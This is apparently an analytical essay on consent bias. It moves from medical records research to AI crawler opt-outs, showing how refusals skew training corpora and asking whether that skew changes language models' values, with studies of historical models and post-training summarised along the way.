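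To measure consent bias directly, researchers usually need some information about the people who stayed out, and sometimes an outside source has it. Bradley and colleagues could measure the errors in the vaccination surveys because the government had counted the doses. The New Zealand figures exist because somebody held data on the women who hadn't consented. The need for such information is a good argument for keeping anonymous totals even where the law protects individual records.

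Porsdam Mann and colleagues think the danger of bias is serious enough to support waiving consent. They cite reviews that found differences between consenters and non-consenters, and simulations in which small biases produced false results. Their most striking example is the Hamburg Cancer Registry, where registrations fell by 70% after a consent requirement was introduced, and research on the registry stopped. The case shows the effect of losing data, but not how the missing patients differed from the rest.

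Ploug disputes that consent bias justifies waiving consent. A smaller sample and a difference in age or education are conditions for consent bias, but they don't prove that a result is wrong. He would require evidence that the bias is widespread or likely in the particular project, and that the mistaken result is likely to reach clinical practice and cause significant harm. Even then, he argues, bias can't create a duty to take part. At most it supports compulsory use of records if patients already have such a duty, and he denies that the duty of easy rescue gives them one.

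He is right that making a study more accurate doesn't by itself oblige anyone to contribute, just as a scientist's need for a rare blood type doesn't give her a claim on the person who has it. But defenders of waivers can rely on the public-health argument, which doesn't assume a duty to contribute. Consent bias matters to that argument because it affects how much good the research can do.

Ploug's demand for proof is harder to accept in full. If Groenwold and colleagues are right, researchers often can't show how large the bias is without data on the people who refused, so whoever carries the burden of proof will usually lose. A sensible compromise would be to ask researchers to show, from registries or earlier studies, that the likely refusers differ on something closely tied to the result. The New Zealand registry would meet this standard for a study of cancer survival, but a survey that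 found only that consenters were slightly older would not.

Song (2024), in *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*, adds an argument from fairness. People left out of genetic research may later receive treatments that suit them less well, and they often get poor medical care already. Song would allow some studies of existing records to go ahead without consent if researchers strengthened privacy protection and assessed the risks first. But Song also gives distrust as one reason these people are left out, and using their records without consent would give them another reason for distrust, even though it would improve the data.

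Researchers can often reduce the bias without a waiver. In the opt-in studies that de Man and colleagues pooled, the average consent rate was 56.5% when patients were asked by post and 85.5% when they were asked in conversation. Postal studies averaged 75.5% with reminders and 52.9% without. The studies covered different patients, so the method may not explain the whole difference. A doctor who asks face to face can also put pressure on a patient.

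Opt-out schemes keep even more people in, provided the public accepts them. In the first five months of a Texas scheme for research on blood left over from newborn screening, parents opted out for only 6,900 of 240,000 babies. Even so, by June 2012 state law required opt-in before anyone could release identifiable samples for research.

People may become more willing to let researchers use records without consent when they understand how requiring consent can bias a study. Hill and colleagues held discussion groups with 19 British men aged 54 to 69, who were evenly divided on the question at first. After a presentation on selection bias, the reluctant men became more accepting. But only 59 of the about 320 men invited had agreed to take part, so the study provides little evidence about those who had not.

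## What consent-filtered text leaves out

A consent-filtered corpus leaves out material because someone refused permission or did not give it. Researchers have worked out what is missing by studying the websites that refuse AI crawlers. Anyone can see which sites refuse, what they contain and how much of an older corpus came from them, since a newspaper that turns away crawlers still publishes its articles. Medical researchers, by contrast, often know little about the patients who refuse consent.

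### How refusals spread

Longpre and colleagues used archived copies of robots.txt files to track when sites in three large corpora began refusing crawlers. In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from sites that refused all access to at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers. By April 2024, the figure was 5% to 7%. Between those dates, OpenAI published the name of its crawler, GPTBot, which let site owners refuse it specifically.

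Owners of large sites refused consent most often. Across the roughly 4,000 domains that supplied the most text, the share of tokens under restriction rose in a year from under 3% to between 20% and 33%, depending on the corpus. For news sites in that group, the share rose from 3% to nearly 45%. Most owners of small sites did nothing, and they probably still rarely refuse, given the low opt-out rates in Lawenda's October 2026 survey.

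The amount of text a consent filter removes depends heavily on which refusals it counts. In C4, a corpus that Google built from a 2019 crawl, robots.txt files restricted about 5% of the tokens by April 2024, but terms of service restricted about 45%. Most crawlers ignore those terms, which are written in prose for human readers.

What gets left out also depends on which crawlers a site names. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, of the sites that blocked any of the organisations studied, 91.5% blocked OpenAI, 83.4% blocked Common Crawl and only 52.2% blocked Meta. Smaller sites are less thorough. Lawenda found that among European sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, the share also blocking Common Crawl ranged from 18% in Hungary to 53% in Poland. Pages from sites that don't block Common Crawl can still reach a developer through its archive.

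### Which news sites refuse

For *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) checked the robots.txt files of the million most visited websites in September 2025. GPTBot was blocked by 10.6% of them and by 25.2% of the top thousand. More than 14% of news and entertainment sites blocked it, compared with 4% of shopping sites.

They then looked at 3,668 news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check, an organisation that rates news sources, had labelled for political leaning and accuracy.

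| Rating of the outlet | Share that blocks GPTBot |
|---|---|
| Politically neutral | 58.0% |
| Left-leaning | 19.6% |
| Right-leaning | 4.1% |
| High factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| Mixed factual accuracy | 8.4% |
| Low factual accuracy | 3.7% |

The differences are very large, but both sets of ratings describe the same outlets, and the comparison doesn't separate politics from accuracy or business size. A right-leaning outlet may leave GPTBot unblocked because it is small.

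A second measure gives a different result for left-leaning and right-leaning sites. Earlier researchers matched Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared their links. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti applied these scores to about 15,200 sites, not all of them news outlets. Among sites with a politically balanced audience, 18.5% blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of sites with a strongly Democratic audience and 7.0% of those with a strongly Republican one.

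The political centre loses more text than the extremes, whether outlets are classified by rating or by audience. If left- and right-leaning outlets started with equal amounts of text, the refusal rates based on ratings would leave the right with about 54% of their combined remaining text, while those based on audience would leave the two sides with equal amounts.

The gap in blocking rates between balanced and partisan sites is recent. In September 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 2.6% of sites with balanced audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler, compared with 3.0% of the others.

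*Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, which Media Bias/Fact Check considers unreliable and which include sites that promote conspiracy theories. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones completely disallowed at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. In archived files, the rate for reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to nearly 60% in May 2025, while the rate for misinformation sites rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%.

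Popularity doesn't explain all of this difference. Ten of the 14 working misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most visited sites did not completely ban any AI crawler. The difference more likely reflects what each kind of site has to sell. A newspaper spends money on reporting and may hope to license it, while a site that exists to spread a message has little reason to keep it out of a chatbot. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues also suggest that misinformation sites may lack the awareness or technical skill to refuse, but they did not test any of these explanations.

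Some refusals reflect one owner's policy rather than many separate decisions. The three sites with the longest lists of banned AI crawlers, 54 each, are Arkansas and Tennessee newspapers owned by the same company.

A site can also block a crawler at the server, regardless of its robots.txt file. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by requesting each site's homepage under the names of two crawlers associated with Anthropic. When they used the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites refused to return the page. For Anthropic-AI, the rates were 18.0% and 10.2%. The gap in robots.txt files therefore probably overstates the difference in what ClaudeBot can collect.

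Publishers that refuse some crawlers may still license their text to other developers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that, following licensing deals, The Wall Street Journal, The Times, Le Monde and several other newspapers allow OpenAI's crawlers while disallowing others. A developer that can afford such deals recovers some of the missing news, so the same refusals leave a bigger gap in a university's corpus than in OpenAI's.

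### From refusal rates to a corpus's balance

A high refusal rate among good newspapers doesn't by itself say how much a corpus changes. Suppose that a kind of text makes up a share *s* of the corpus, that a fraction *a* of it disappears through refusals, and that a fraction *b* of everything else disappears too. Its new share is:

new share = *s*(1 − *a*) / [*s*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *s*)(1 − *b*)]

If 30% of the text comes from hyperpartisan sites, meaning those with a strongly one-sided audience, then sites refuse consent for about 7% of that text and 18.5% of the rest. Filtering raises the hyperpartisan share to about 33%. The shift is modest because more than four-fifths of the balanced sites don't refuse.

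The gap between reputable and misinformation sites has a larger effect. If a collection is 10% misinformation and 90% reputable news, removing the 9.1% of misinformation sites and 60.0% of reputable sites that refuse AI crawlers doubles the misinformation share to about 20%. This is an upper bound because it assumes that a site that bans any AI crawler is unavailable to every developer. In May 2025, 52.5% of reputable sites and 4.8% of misinformation sites banned GPTBot, and removing only those sites would give a share of about 18%.

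Most of a real corpus is not news. In a more realistic example, 1% of the text is misinformation, 10% is reputable news and 89% comes from other sites, which block GPTBot at the same rate as the top million sites, 10.6%. After filtering, misinformation is still only about 1.1% of the corpus, but reputable news falls from ten pages for each page of misinformation to about five. This change would matter most on subjects that only news sites and their imitators write about.

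None of these examples accounts for the size of each site. Corpora are measured in tokens, so one large newspaper's refusal can remove more text than a thousand blogs could supply.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also measured the change in a real corpus called FineWeb, which is a cleaned selection of English text from Common Crawl. Their paper gives several growth figures that are easy to confuse.

| What they measured | Earlier | Later |
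|---|---|---|
| Text from sites with hyperpartisan audiences, 2020 and 2025 | 27.7% | 31.0% |
| Text rated hyperpartisan right by Media Bias/Fact Check, 2020 and 2025 | 19.3% | 24.8% |
| Text rated hyperpartisan left by Media Bias/Fact Check, 2020 and 2025 | 18.9% | 22.4% |
| Text from outlets rated high for factual accuracy, 2020 and 2025 | 0.46% | 0.26% |

The figures for partisan text are presumably shares of the text from rated sites, since most web pages have nothing to do with politics. In their discussion, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also report that text from hyperpartisan domains grew by 54.6% on the left and 43.5% on the right between the periods before and after 2023, while text from balanced domains fell by 11.3%. If these groups make up all the text counted, the hyperpartisan share started at about 19%, so this can't be the same comparison as the one that starts at 27.7%.

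The audience-based measure best matches the worked example. Applied to a starting share of 27.7%, the refusal rates by audience predict a share of about 30.4%, close to the 31.0% that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found. But they explicitly do not infer a cause. The share could also have risen because partisan sites published more, because Common Crawl visited different pages, or because ordinary sites wrote more about politics and attracted a more partisan audience. Separating these causes would require rebuilding the 2025 corpus with the refused pages put back.

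Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also sampled five million sentences from each group to find word pairs that appear together unusually often in hyperpartisan text. On left-leaning sites these included "climate" with "change" and "union" with "workers", and on right-leaning sites "pro" with "life" and "faith" with "God". Near "immigrant", left-leaning sites often used "detention" and right-leaning sites "illegal". A corpus with more hyperpartisan text will contain more of both vocabularies.

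### Applying today's refusals to yesterday's pages

Common Crawl checks a site's robots.txt file when it fetches a page, and keeps the page even if the site later blocks the crawler. A newspaper that began blocking the crawler in 2023 may therefore have years of older articles in the archive and nothing newer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from popular sites in FineWeb-Edu, a part of FineWeb chosen for its educational value. More than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that Common Crawl was blocked from fetching by August 2025.

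Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, tested the effect of applying refusals retroactively. They took the whole of FineWeb-Edu and removed pages that their sites had closed to AI crawlers as of January 2025, regardless of when Common Crawl had collected them. The dataset lost 8% of its tokens. The loss is smaller than in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample partly because FineWeb-Edu also contains many little-visited sites, which refuse less often.

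Consent filtering removed more medical text than news. Among the 50 sites that lost the most pages, nine medical sites, including WebMD and Healthline, lost about 10 billion tokens. Ten news sites lost about 1 billion, and six mathematics and science sites lost 1.4 billion. The overall mix of topics and formats hardly changed, although the shares of news articles and of science and technology fell and that of personal blogs rose.

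Fan and colleagues then trained two models with 1.5 billion parameters each (the internal numbers that training adjusts), one on the original corpus and one on the filtered version, using 100 billion tokens for each. On ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, the first model averaged 42.5% and the second 42.8%, a difference small enough to be chance. They next removed the sites of 1,158 news publishers, including those that had not refused, which cut another 4% of the tokens. A model trained on the remaining text averaged 42.6%.

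The model trained on the filtered corpus did worse on facts taken from tables and lists, and on false statements written to mislead. In another experiment, the researchers added the refused medical pages back near the end of a longer training run of 1.7 trillion tokens. The model's score on questions about biomedical research rose from 61.4% to 63.0%, but the same step had brought no improvement in a shorter run. All these models were small, and a larger one might learn from rare pages that a small model can't absorb. None of the tests required a moral or political judgement.

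News may have been easy to do without because so much of it is copied on other sites. Before filtering, 0.354% of the documents shared a passage of 50 consecutive words with a New York Times page. After filtering, 0.267% still did, so three-quarters of the overlap remained, because other sites had quoted or republished the articles. The newspaper's refusal limits copying from its own site more effectively than it keeps its reporting out of a model.

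Apertus, a family of Swiss language models, used retroactive opt-outs on a much larger scale. Its developers removed pages from earlier years if their sites refused AI crawlers in January 2025. The universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released the models in September 2025, and several of Fan's co-authors helped lead the project. They trained the larger version, which has 70 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages, roughly 40% of them non-English.

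Apertus excluded pages from earlier crawls if their site had refused AI training by January 2025. This rule is much fairer to site owners than checking only at the time of the crawl, because someone who ran a health site in 2015 had no reason to ban AI training. But a refusal made in February 2025 came too late. If a site had closed before the cutoff, nobody could add a refusal to it, and if somebody else had bought the domain, the new owner decided about the old owner's pages.

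Apertus is still trained mainly on web text, so its sources are much like those of other models. A developer who wants permission, rather than just the absence of a refusal, has to start with different material.

### Open licences and expired copyright

Two large collections contain only text that the public may legally reuse. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) contains eight terabytes of mostly English text from 30 sources, and *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about 2 trillion tokens in many languages. Both include works whose copyright has expired, government documents that anyone may copy, and works under licences that allow any use, including commercial.

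Common Corpus reads very little like the web:

| Part of Common Corpus | Tokens (billions) | Share | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Culture | 886 | 44% | Old books and newspapers |
| Government | 407 | 20% | Laws, court rulings, patent documents, financial reports |
| Code | 283 | 14% | Openly licensed software |
| Science | 281 | 14% | Research papers and theses |
| Web | 73 | 4% | Wikipedia, question-and-answer forums, video transcripts |
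| Facts from Wikidata | 68 | 3% | Database entries turned into sentences |

Documents from the American patent office make up a tenth of the collection, nearly three times as much text as the whole web part. Patents are also the second-largest source in the Common Pile, which includes research papers, American court decisions going back centuries, British parliamentary debates, technical support chats and transcripts of 1.1 million YouTube videos.

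This material contains little about everyday life. Kandpal and colleagues report that personal blogs, tutorials, hobbies and sports are poorly represented. They trained otherwise identical small models on several corpora, and the Common Pile model beat those trained on earlier openly licensed collections. It also did better than a model trained on FineWeb on academic questions, but clearly worse on tests of common sense about ordinary situations. Larger models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as older models trained on similar amounts of unlicensed text.

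The books and cultural material in these datasets also tend to be old. Books published in the United States before 1929 were out of copyright when the Common Pile's curators collected them, while most later ones were not. Much of the cultural material in Common Corpus comes from the 18th and 19th centuries, and all of it is at least 80 years old. Langlais and colleagues warn that many of these texts fall short of modern ethical standards, so they trained a classifier to find toxic passages and used it to filter the material. Removing those passages doesn't add the opinions of people whom a newspaper in 1890 would never have printed.

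European institutions strongly influence how much text Common Corpus has in each language. It contains 36 billion tokens of Latin, 16 times as much as Chinese and 78 times as much as Hindi. Maltese, with about half a million speakers, has 3.6 billion tokens, more than Arabic or Chinese. One reason is that the European Union publishes its laws in all 24 of its official languages. Another is that Langlais and colleagues collected old books and newspapers only from institutions in the United States and the European Union.

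In Common Corpus, the field for a text's creator names the institution that published or collected it, so researchers have to infer who wrote it from its source. The writers include judges, legislators, patent lawyers, scientists, programmers and the staff of old newspapers. Most of these occupations excluded women for much of the period the texts cover, and women are also underrepresented in some newer sources. Surveys by the Wikimedia Foundation have found that fewer than one in five Wikipedia editors are women, and more than nine in ten respondents to Stack Overflow's 2022 survey of programmers were men.

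Most of the people whose writing is in these collections did not agree to its use. About 57% of Common Corpus is in the public domain, which usually means that the author's rights have expired or never existed. A dead novelist has not consented, and neither has the clerk who typed a patent examiner's letter. Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that open licences don't settle the question of consent either. These collections largely solve the copyright problem, but they are much weaker evidence of consent than their reputation suggests.

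A licence and a robots.txt file can also conflict. BioMed Central, which publishes openly licensed medical research, was among the sites that lost the most text under Fan and colleagues' filter. Kandpal and colleagues include openly licensed medical papers from a government archive. A developer who follows robots.txt could therefore have to exclude an article that a developer who follows licences could use.

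A developer who respects robots.txt keeps most of the writers in ordinary web training data, but one who uses only the openly licensed Common Corpus replaces nearly all of them. Langlais and colleagues found that less than 2% of the pages in FineWeb's thousand largest domains overlapped with Common Corpus.

### The web was never a neutral sample

No developer has an ideal record of what humanity thinks, so it would be unfair to judge consent-filtered corpora against one. More than two billion people were still offline in 2025, and most people online write little that a crawler can collect. About half of the million most visited sites are mainly in English. The next most common languages, Japanese and Spanish, have about 6% each, although these figures undercount Chinese because few people in China use the browser whose data was used for the rankings.

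Ordinary web corpora also contain less argument and conversation than readers might expect. In C4, a business describing its services is more typical than two people debating abortion. Longpre and colleagues estimated that websites of organisations and individuals supplied about 49% of C4's tokens, blogs 23%, shops 20%, news 12%, and social media and forums only 5%. Some sites fall into more than one category, and the margins of error are wide.

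Developers then discard most of the web for reasons unrelated to consent. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the banned-word list Google used to clean C4. The list removed 42% of the documents that were probably in African American English and 32% of those in English associated with Hispanic speakers, but only 6% of those in white American English. It also removed many harmless pages that mentioned gay or lesbian people.

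Quality filters can also favour some social groups. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Suchin Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt the kind of filter OpenAI used for GPT-3 and ran it on articles from American high school newspapers. It gave higher scores to articles from schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas. The other schools' lower scores did not result from anyone there refusing consent.

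These filters can also remove much more text than refusals do. To make FineWeb-Edu, its developers had a language model score sample pages for educational value, then trained a smaller program to score the rest. Since 2022, about 9.7% of FineWeb's tokens have scored high enough to qualify. The quality filter rejects about 90 of every 100 tokens, and retroactive opt-outs remove less than one more. The opt-outs can still do harm, because they fall mainly on medicine, science and news. But a developer who refuses to honor opt-outs because they would distort the corpus should worry at least as much about the quality filter.

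There is little sign so far that refusals are making web text worse overall. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti scored samples from every FineWeb release since 2015 and found that the share of educational text had grown from an average of 8.3% before 2022. The scores measure only educational value, so that share could rise even as accurate news became scarcer.

Developers also decide how often to train on each source. Kandpal and colleagues gave patents less weight than their volume would suggest. They also repeated smaller sources up to six times in a run of 1 trillion tokens because they thought those sources were better. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti propose adjusting these frequencies to correct for refusals to consent. If half of the neutral newspapers refuse, a developer could include the other half twice.

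Like reweighting a survey, repeating the newspapers that still allow crawling works only if they resemble those that don't. If the papers that refuse are mostly large ones with foreign correspondents, a model trained twice on small local papers will get the right amount of neutral news but still learn less about foreign wars.

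## Whether a skewed corpus gives a model skewed values

A skewed corpus can leave a model knowing less about foreign wars without changing its answers about when a war is just. Writers' refusals to let their work be used for training can change a model's values only if the writers who refuse hold different opinions from those who don't, the remaining pages don't make up for the loss, the pretrained model answers moral and political questions differently as a result, and the difference survives post-training. Most of the evidence on these steps comes from studies that weren't about consent, so it shows more about what a skewed corpus can do than about what refusals have done.

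### From missing writers to missing opinions

A writer's opinions may remain in a corpus after her work is removed. When Fan and colleagues removed the sites that refuse AI crawlers, most of the overlap with The New York Times remained because of copies on other sites. Opinions spread even more easily than passages, because people can restate an argument in their own words. If a corpus excludes a newspaper's editorials in favour of a carbon tax, a model can still learn the argument from thousands of other pages.

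Views with few published defenders are more easily distorted when a site withholds its text from training. Suppose a small religious movement debates medical ethics on one forum, and most other pages about the movement come from its critics. If the forum's owner blocks crawlers, the model will learn about the movement mainly from those critics. An ordinary test of political opinion would probably not detect the loss.

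Among the news sites that Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied, politically neutral outlets refuse consent to AI training far more often than partisan ones. The most likely effect is therefore a shortage of moderate text, rather than a swing to the left or right. A test that only places a model on a left-right scale could miss this effect.

### How researchers measure a model's values

The most common method is to ask a model whether it agrees with statements from a survey. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, used 239 policy statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries. One statement is that all parents should get free childcare at least three days a week. They wrote each statement in six forms, including a negation and a reversed version, and combined every form with 12 sets of instructions.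 They collected 30 answers to each of the 72 combinations, or 2,160 answers per statement.

A score of 1 means a model consistently supports a policy, and −1 means it consistently opposes the policy. A score near zero is harder to interpret, because the model may have no clear leaning or may be bad at following instructions.

Researchers need to repeat a question in different wordings because a model answers by predicting what text comes next, and the wording affects the prediction. A model may answer a question phrased like a campaign leaflet differently from the same question phrased like an exam paper. If the two answers are about equally probable, a trivial change of wording can change which one the model gives.

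Some researchers make models choose between fixed answers. In *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked two models to complete sentences with a moral judgement. One completed "For a woman to end a pregnancy is" as a sentence about childbirth, so the researchers added the word "deliberately". The other, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, avoided taking a side in 94 of 300 trial answers, so they restricted it to two options. Its answers show which side it picks when forced to, but it might never pick one for an ordinary user. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, found the same problem with a popular political questionnaire, which models answered differently when they weren't forced to choose.

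Open-ended answers are closer to ordinary use. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) asked their models 550 questions on 11 topics, including whether to stop immigration, and let them reply freely. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then rated each reply as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 and reported 92% agreement. However, GPT-4o has leanings of its own, which could affect which replies it rates as neutral.

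### Political text in training data

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023), an early experiment by Shangbin Feng and colleagues, directly tested whether political text changes a model. The researchers further trained copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning news and Reddit posts. The copies generally moved towards the politics of the text they were trained on, though most of the shifts were small. They also judged hate speech and misinformation differently depending on the target or the source. An uneven balance of ordinary opinions was enough to produce these effects, even without abusive text.

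The copies differed only in the added text, so this is evidence of cause and effect. But each copy received text from one part of the political spectrum, whereas a consent filter removes some of the text from a mixed corpus.

Ceron and colleagues looked for the same link in models that developers had trained from scratch. They sampled between 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each of six training datasets and used language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They also compared the positions in the data with the models' answers on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. In the last column of the table, 1 would mean a perfect match between the two.

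| Training data | Model | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Left-to-right ratio | Correlation with the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 (pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | Olmo 3 base | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb (pretraining) | Falcon 2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile (pretraining) | Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66, not significant |
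| Example answers (post-training) | Olmo 3 after examples | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| Preference pairs (post-training) | Olmo 3 after preferences | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Each covers only eight issues, and the pretraining corpora correlate with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that matches one will match the rest. If Olmo 3's answers correlate at 0.92 with its own corpus, they must correlate at 0.77 or more with any corpus that correlates at 0.96 with that one. So a close match can't show that a model got its opinions from a particular corpus. Ceron and colleagues say that they found an association and did not establish a cause.

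Their counts still help estimate how much a consent filter could matter. Suppose all the political text in Dolma 3 came from news outlets that refuse at the rates Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found, 19.6% for left-leaning outlets and 4.1% for right-leaning ones. Removing the outlets that refuse would lower the left-to-right ratio from 1.77 to about 1.48. The refusal rates based on each site's audience are almost equal for the two sides, so using those instead would hardly change the ratio.

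The four pretraining datasets already have ratios from 1.66 to 2.55, yet all four lean the same way on each of the eight issues. A fall to 1.48 would probably not reverse a model's position on any issue, though it could weaken some positions. On free-market economic policy, for example, the strength of that lean differs significantly between the datasets.

In this comparison, Ceron and colleagues could not have detected a loss of moderate text, which is the change the refusals make most likely. They counted centrist documents as neutral, in the same category as recipes and product pages.

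State control of the media is a more severe kind of selection. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) combined six studies and concluded that governments already influence models' answers through the training data. They found Chinese state-coordinated media in open corpora, and their pretraining experiments showed that more of this material produced more favourable answers about China's institutions and leaders. They also audited commercial models and compared countries. The effect of refusals should be weaker, because a government that controls the press both suppresses criticism and publishes a great deal of praise, while a site owner who blocks a crawler adds nothing to the corpus.

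### Models that have read only old text

A cautious developer could train only on works whose copyright has expired. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained this way, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. The corpus leaves out later writers and reflects who could get into print at the time. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* finds that the personas talkie produces mostly have the occupations of well-off, literate people, including physicians, journalists and gentlemen.

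Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) relied on an even narrower source in *A Language Model from 1913*. Books from Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of their corpus, which covers 1700 to 1913.

Yakura and colleagues asked two models, Talkie and GPT-5.5, for moral judgements on 12 subjects, including the death penalty, contraception and women in high office. The models took opposite sides on ten of them. For instance, Talkie called interracial marriage unsuccessful "because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

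The result of ten out of twelve doesn't measure how often the two models would disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues deliberately chose contested subjects, some of them from survey questions on which American opinion has changed most. GPT-5.5 also differs from talkie in size and post-training as well as corpus. It is also unclear how well talkie reflects the opinions of its own period. It agreed with the majority in early opinion polls on five of the eight subjects where a comparison was possible, and random answers would have matched on four, on average. The polls date from 1936 to 1969, so opinion may have changed before anyone measured it.

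A model trained on old text doesn't show that text's prejudices in every answer. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained small models on Polish text from before 1918 and prompted them with a phrase of the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia". One model produced the stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, and a larger one invented population statistics. When prompted only with "We are informed from Warsaw that", the larger model wrote a birth notice. A test with only neutral questions might therefore miss that a model becomes hostile when a user names a particular group.

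Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on the web text of FineWeb. The two models performed similarly on language and arithmetic, but the twin knew more. Levine and colleagues say that talkie reflects the values of its texts, but they report comparing only the models' abilities. The twin is available to download from Hugging Face as *talkie web 13b base hf*, so anyone with enough computing power could ask both models the same moral questions, which would be a much cleaner test than comparing talkie with GPT-5.5.

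Even these models show some later influence. Talkie learned about the United Nations, and Luo and colleagues' model learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In Luo and colleagues' corpus, a journal's catalogue date could be the year the journal began, which let in later volumes. They warn that later social values would be harder to detect than later facts.

Levine and colleagues took talkie's first example answers from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and letter-writing guides, but then used a modern Claude model to judge its replies. After this training, an earlier version wrote in lists, like an article on a website. Modern influence of this kind should make a historical model seem more modern than its corpus, so comparing its values with a modern model's would tend to understate the difference.

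Historical models show that changing a corpus completely can have a large effect on a model's values. Retroactive opt-outs removed only 8% of FineWeb-Edu. Common Corpus falls in between, since old cultural material makes up 44% of it. The effect may not grow in proportion to the amount of text removed, because a model needs only a modest number of examples to learn a common opinion. A model that loses 8% of the text in favour of racial equality will still have plenty of examples, whereas talkie had very few.

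### What post-training changes

Developers usually begin post-training with worked examples of good answers. Bhatia and colleagues studied this stage in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using two public sets of examples. WildChat consists of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 72% of its examples on the chosen topics were neutral. Alpaca consists of tasks and answers that a language model wrote, and 67% of its examples were supportive.

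The models quickly took on the stance of the examples they were trained on. When one Llama model was trained on WildChat, its share of neutral answers on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of training. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, its neutral share rose by one point and its supportive share by 15. The pretraining corpus was the same both times. Both datasets were made to teach models to follow instructions, and any effect on political opinions was a side effect.

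The next stage uses pairs of answers to the same question, each labeled with the one that people or another model preferred. Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard sets of such pairs barely change a model's values, because the two answers usually differ in style rather than opinion. But under one training method in their study, the share of supportive answers on climate change rose by 27 percentage points.

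The researchers then wrote artificial pairs of answers to 9,453 prompts, with one answer in each pair supporting a position and the other opposing it. The results depended heavily on the training method. One method, direct preference optimisation, strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured but moved it only partway towards one it didn't. Another hardly changed the answers, because it penalises a model for departing from its starting point. Ratings can therefore override earlier values, provided the raters choose between answers that really disagree and the developer lets the model move far enough.

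This is consistent with Ceron and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3 took broadly the same positions before and after post-training. The example answers used in its post-training leaned the same way as its pretraining corpus, so there was nothing to override. Bhatia and colleagues chose examples with contrasting stances and could see the models follow them. Neither team changed the pretraining corpus while keeping the post-training fixed, which would be needed to test how consent filters affect a model's values.

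*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to answering this question. A reward model is a program that learns from people's ratings and then scores a chatbot's answers during training. Developers usually build one from an existing pretrained model. The researchers found consistent differences in values between reward models built on Meta's Llama and those built on Google's Gemma. They had each reward model score every possible one-token reply to a prompt, then compared the highest- and lowest-scoring words.

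The differences persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on the same type and quantity of rating data. The raters' preferences therefore shape the chatbot through a reward model that already has leanings from pretraining. Llama and Gemma differ in design as well as in their corpora, so the result can't isolate the effect of the text.

A company that notices a skew on a familiar subject, such as immigration, can probably correct it with a few thousand well-chosen examples. It is much less likely to correct a skew it doesn't know about. If a small religious movement's only forum disappears from the corpus, it might not occur to anyone at the company to write examples about the movement's medical ethics.

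### Who supplies the chats and ratings

Post-training data also comes from people who choose to contribute it, or who leave a setting unchanged. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT to anyone who agreed to share the transcripts. The paper warns that many users were probably programmers, because the service was hosted on a website for AI developers. OpenAssistant, whose volunteers wrote messages specifically to train a chatbot, has the same problem in a more extreme form. In a survey of its contributors, 89% were men, and the median age was 26.

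Commercial chatbots have far more users, and mostly train on their chats unless they opt out. Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford reviewed the privacy policies of six American AI companies in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default. Anthropic had not normally trained on consumers' chats until that autumn, when it asked users to choose, with sharing already switched on. Companies generally don't train on business customers' chats unless the customer agrees, so people who use a chatbot mainly at work are probably underrepresented in the training data.

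Users who switch sharing off may care more about privacy than others, or have more sensitive things to discuss. As with medical records, a company can't measure the resulting bias without some information about those users.

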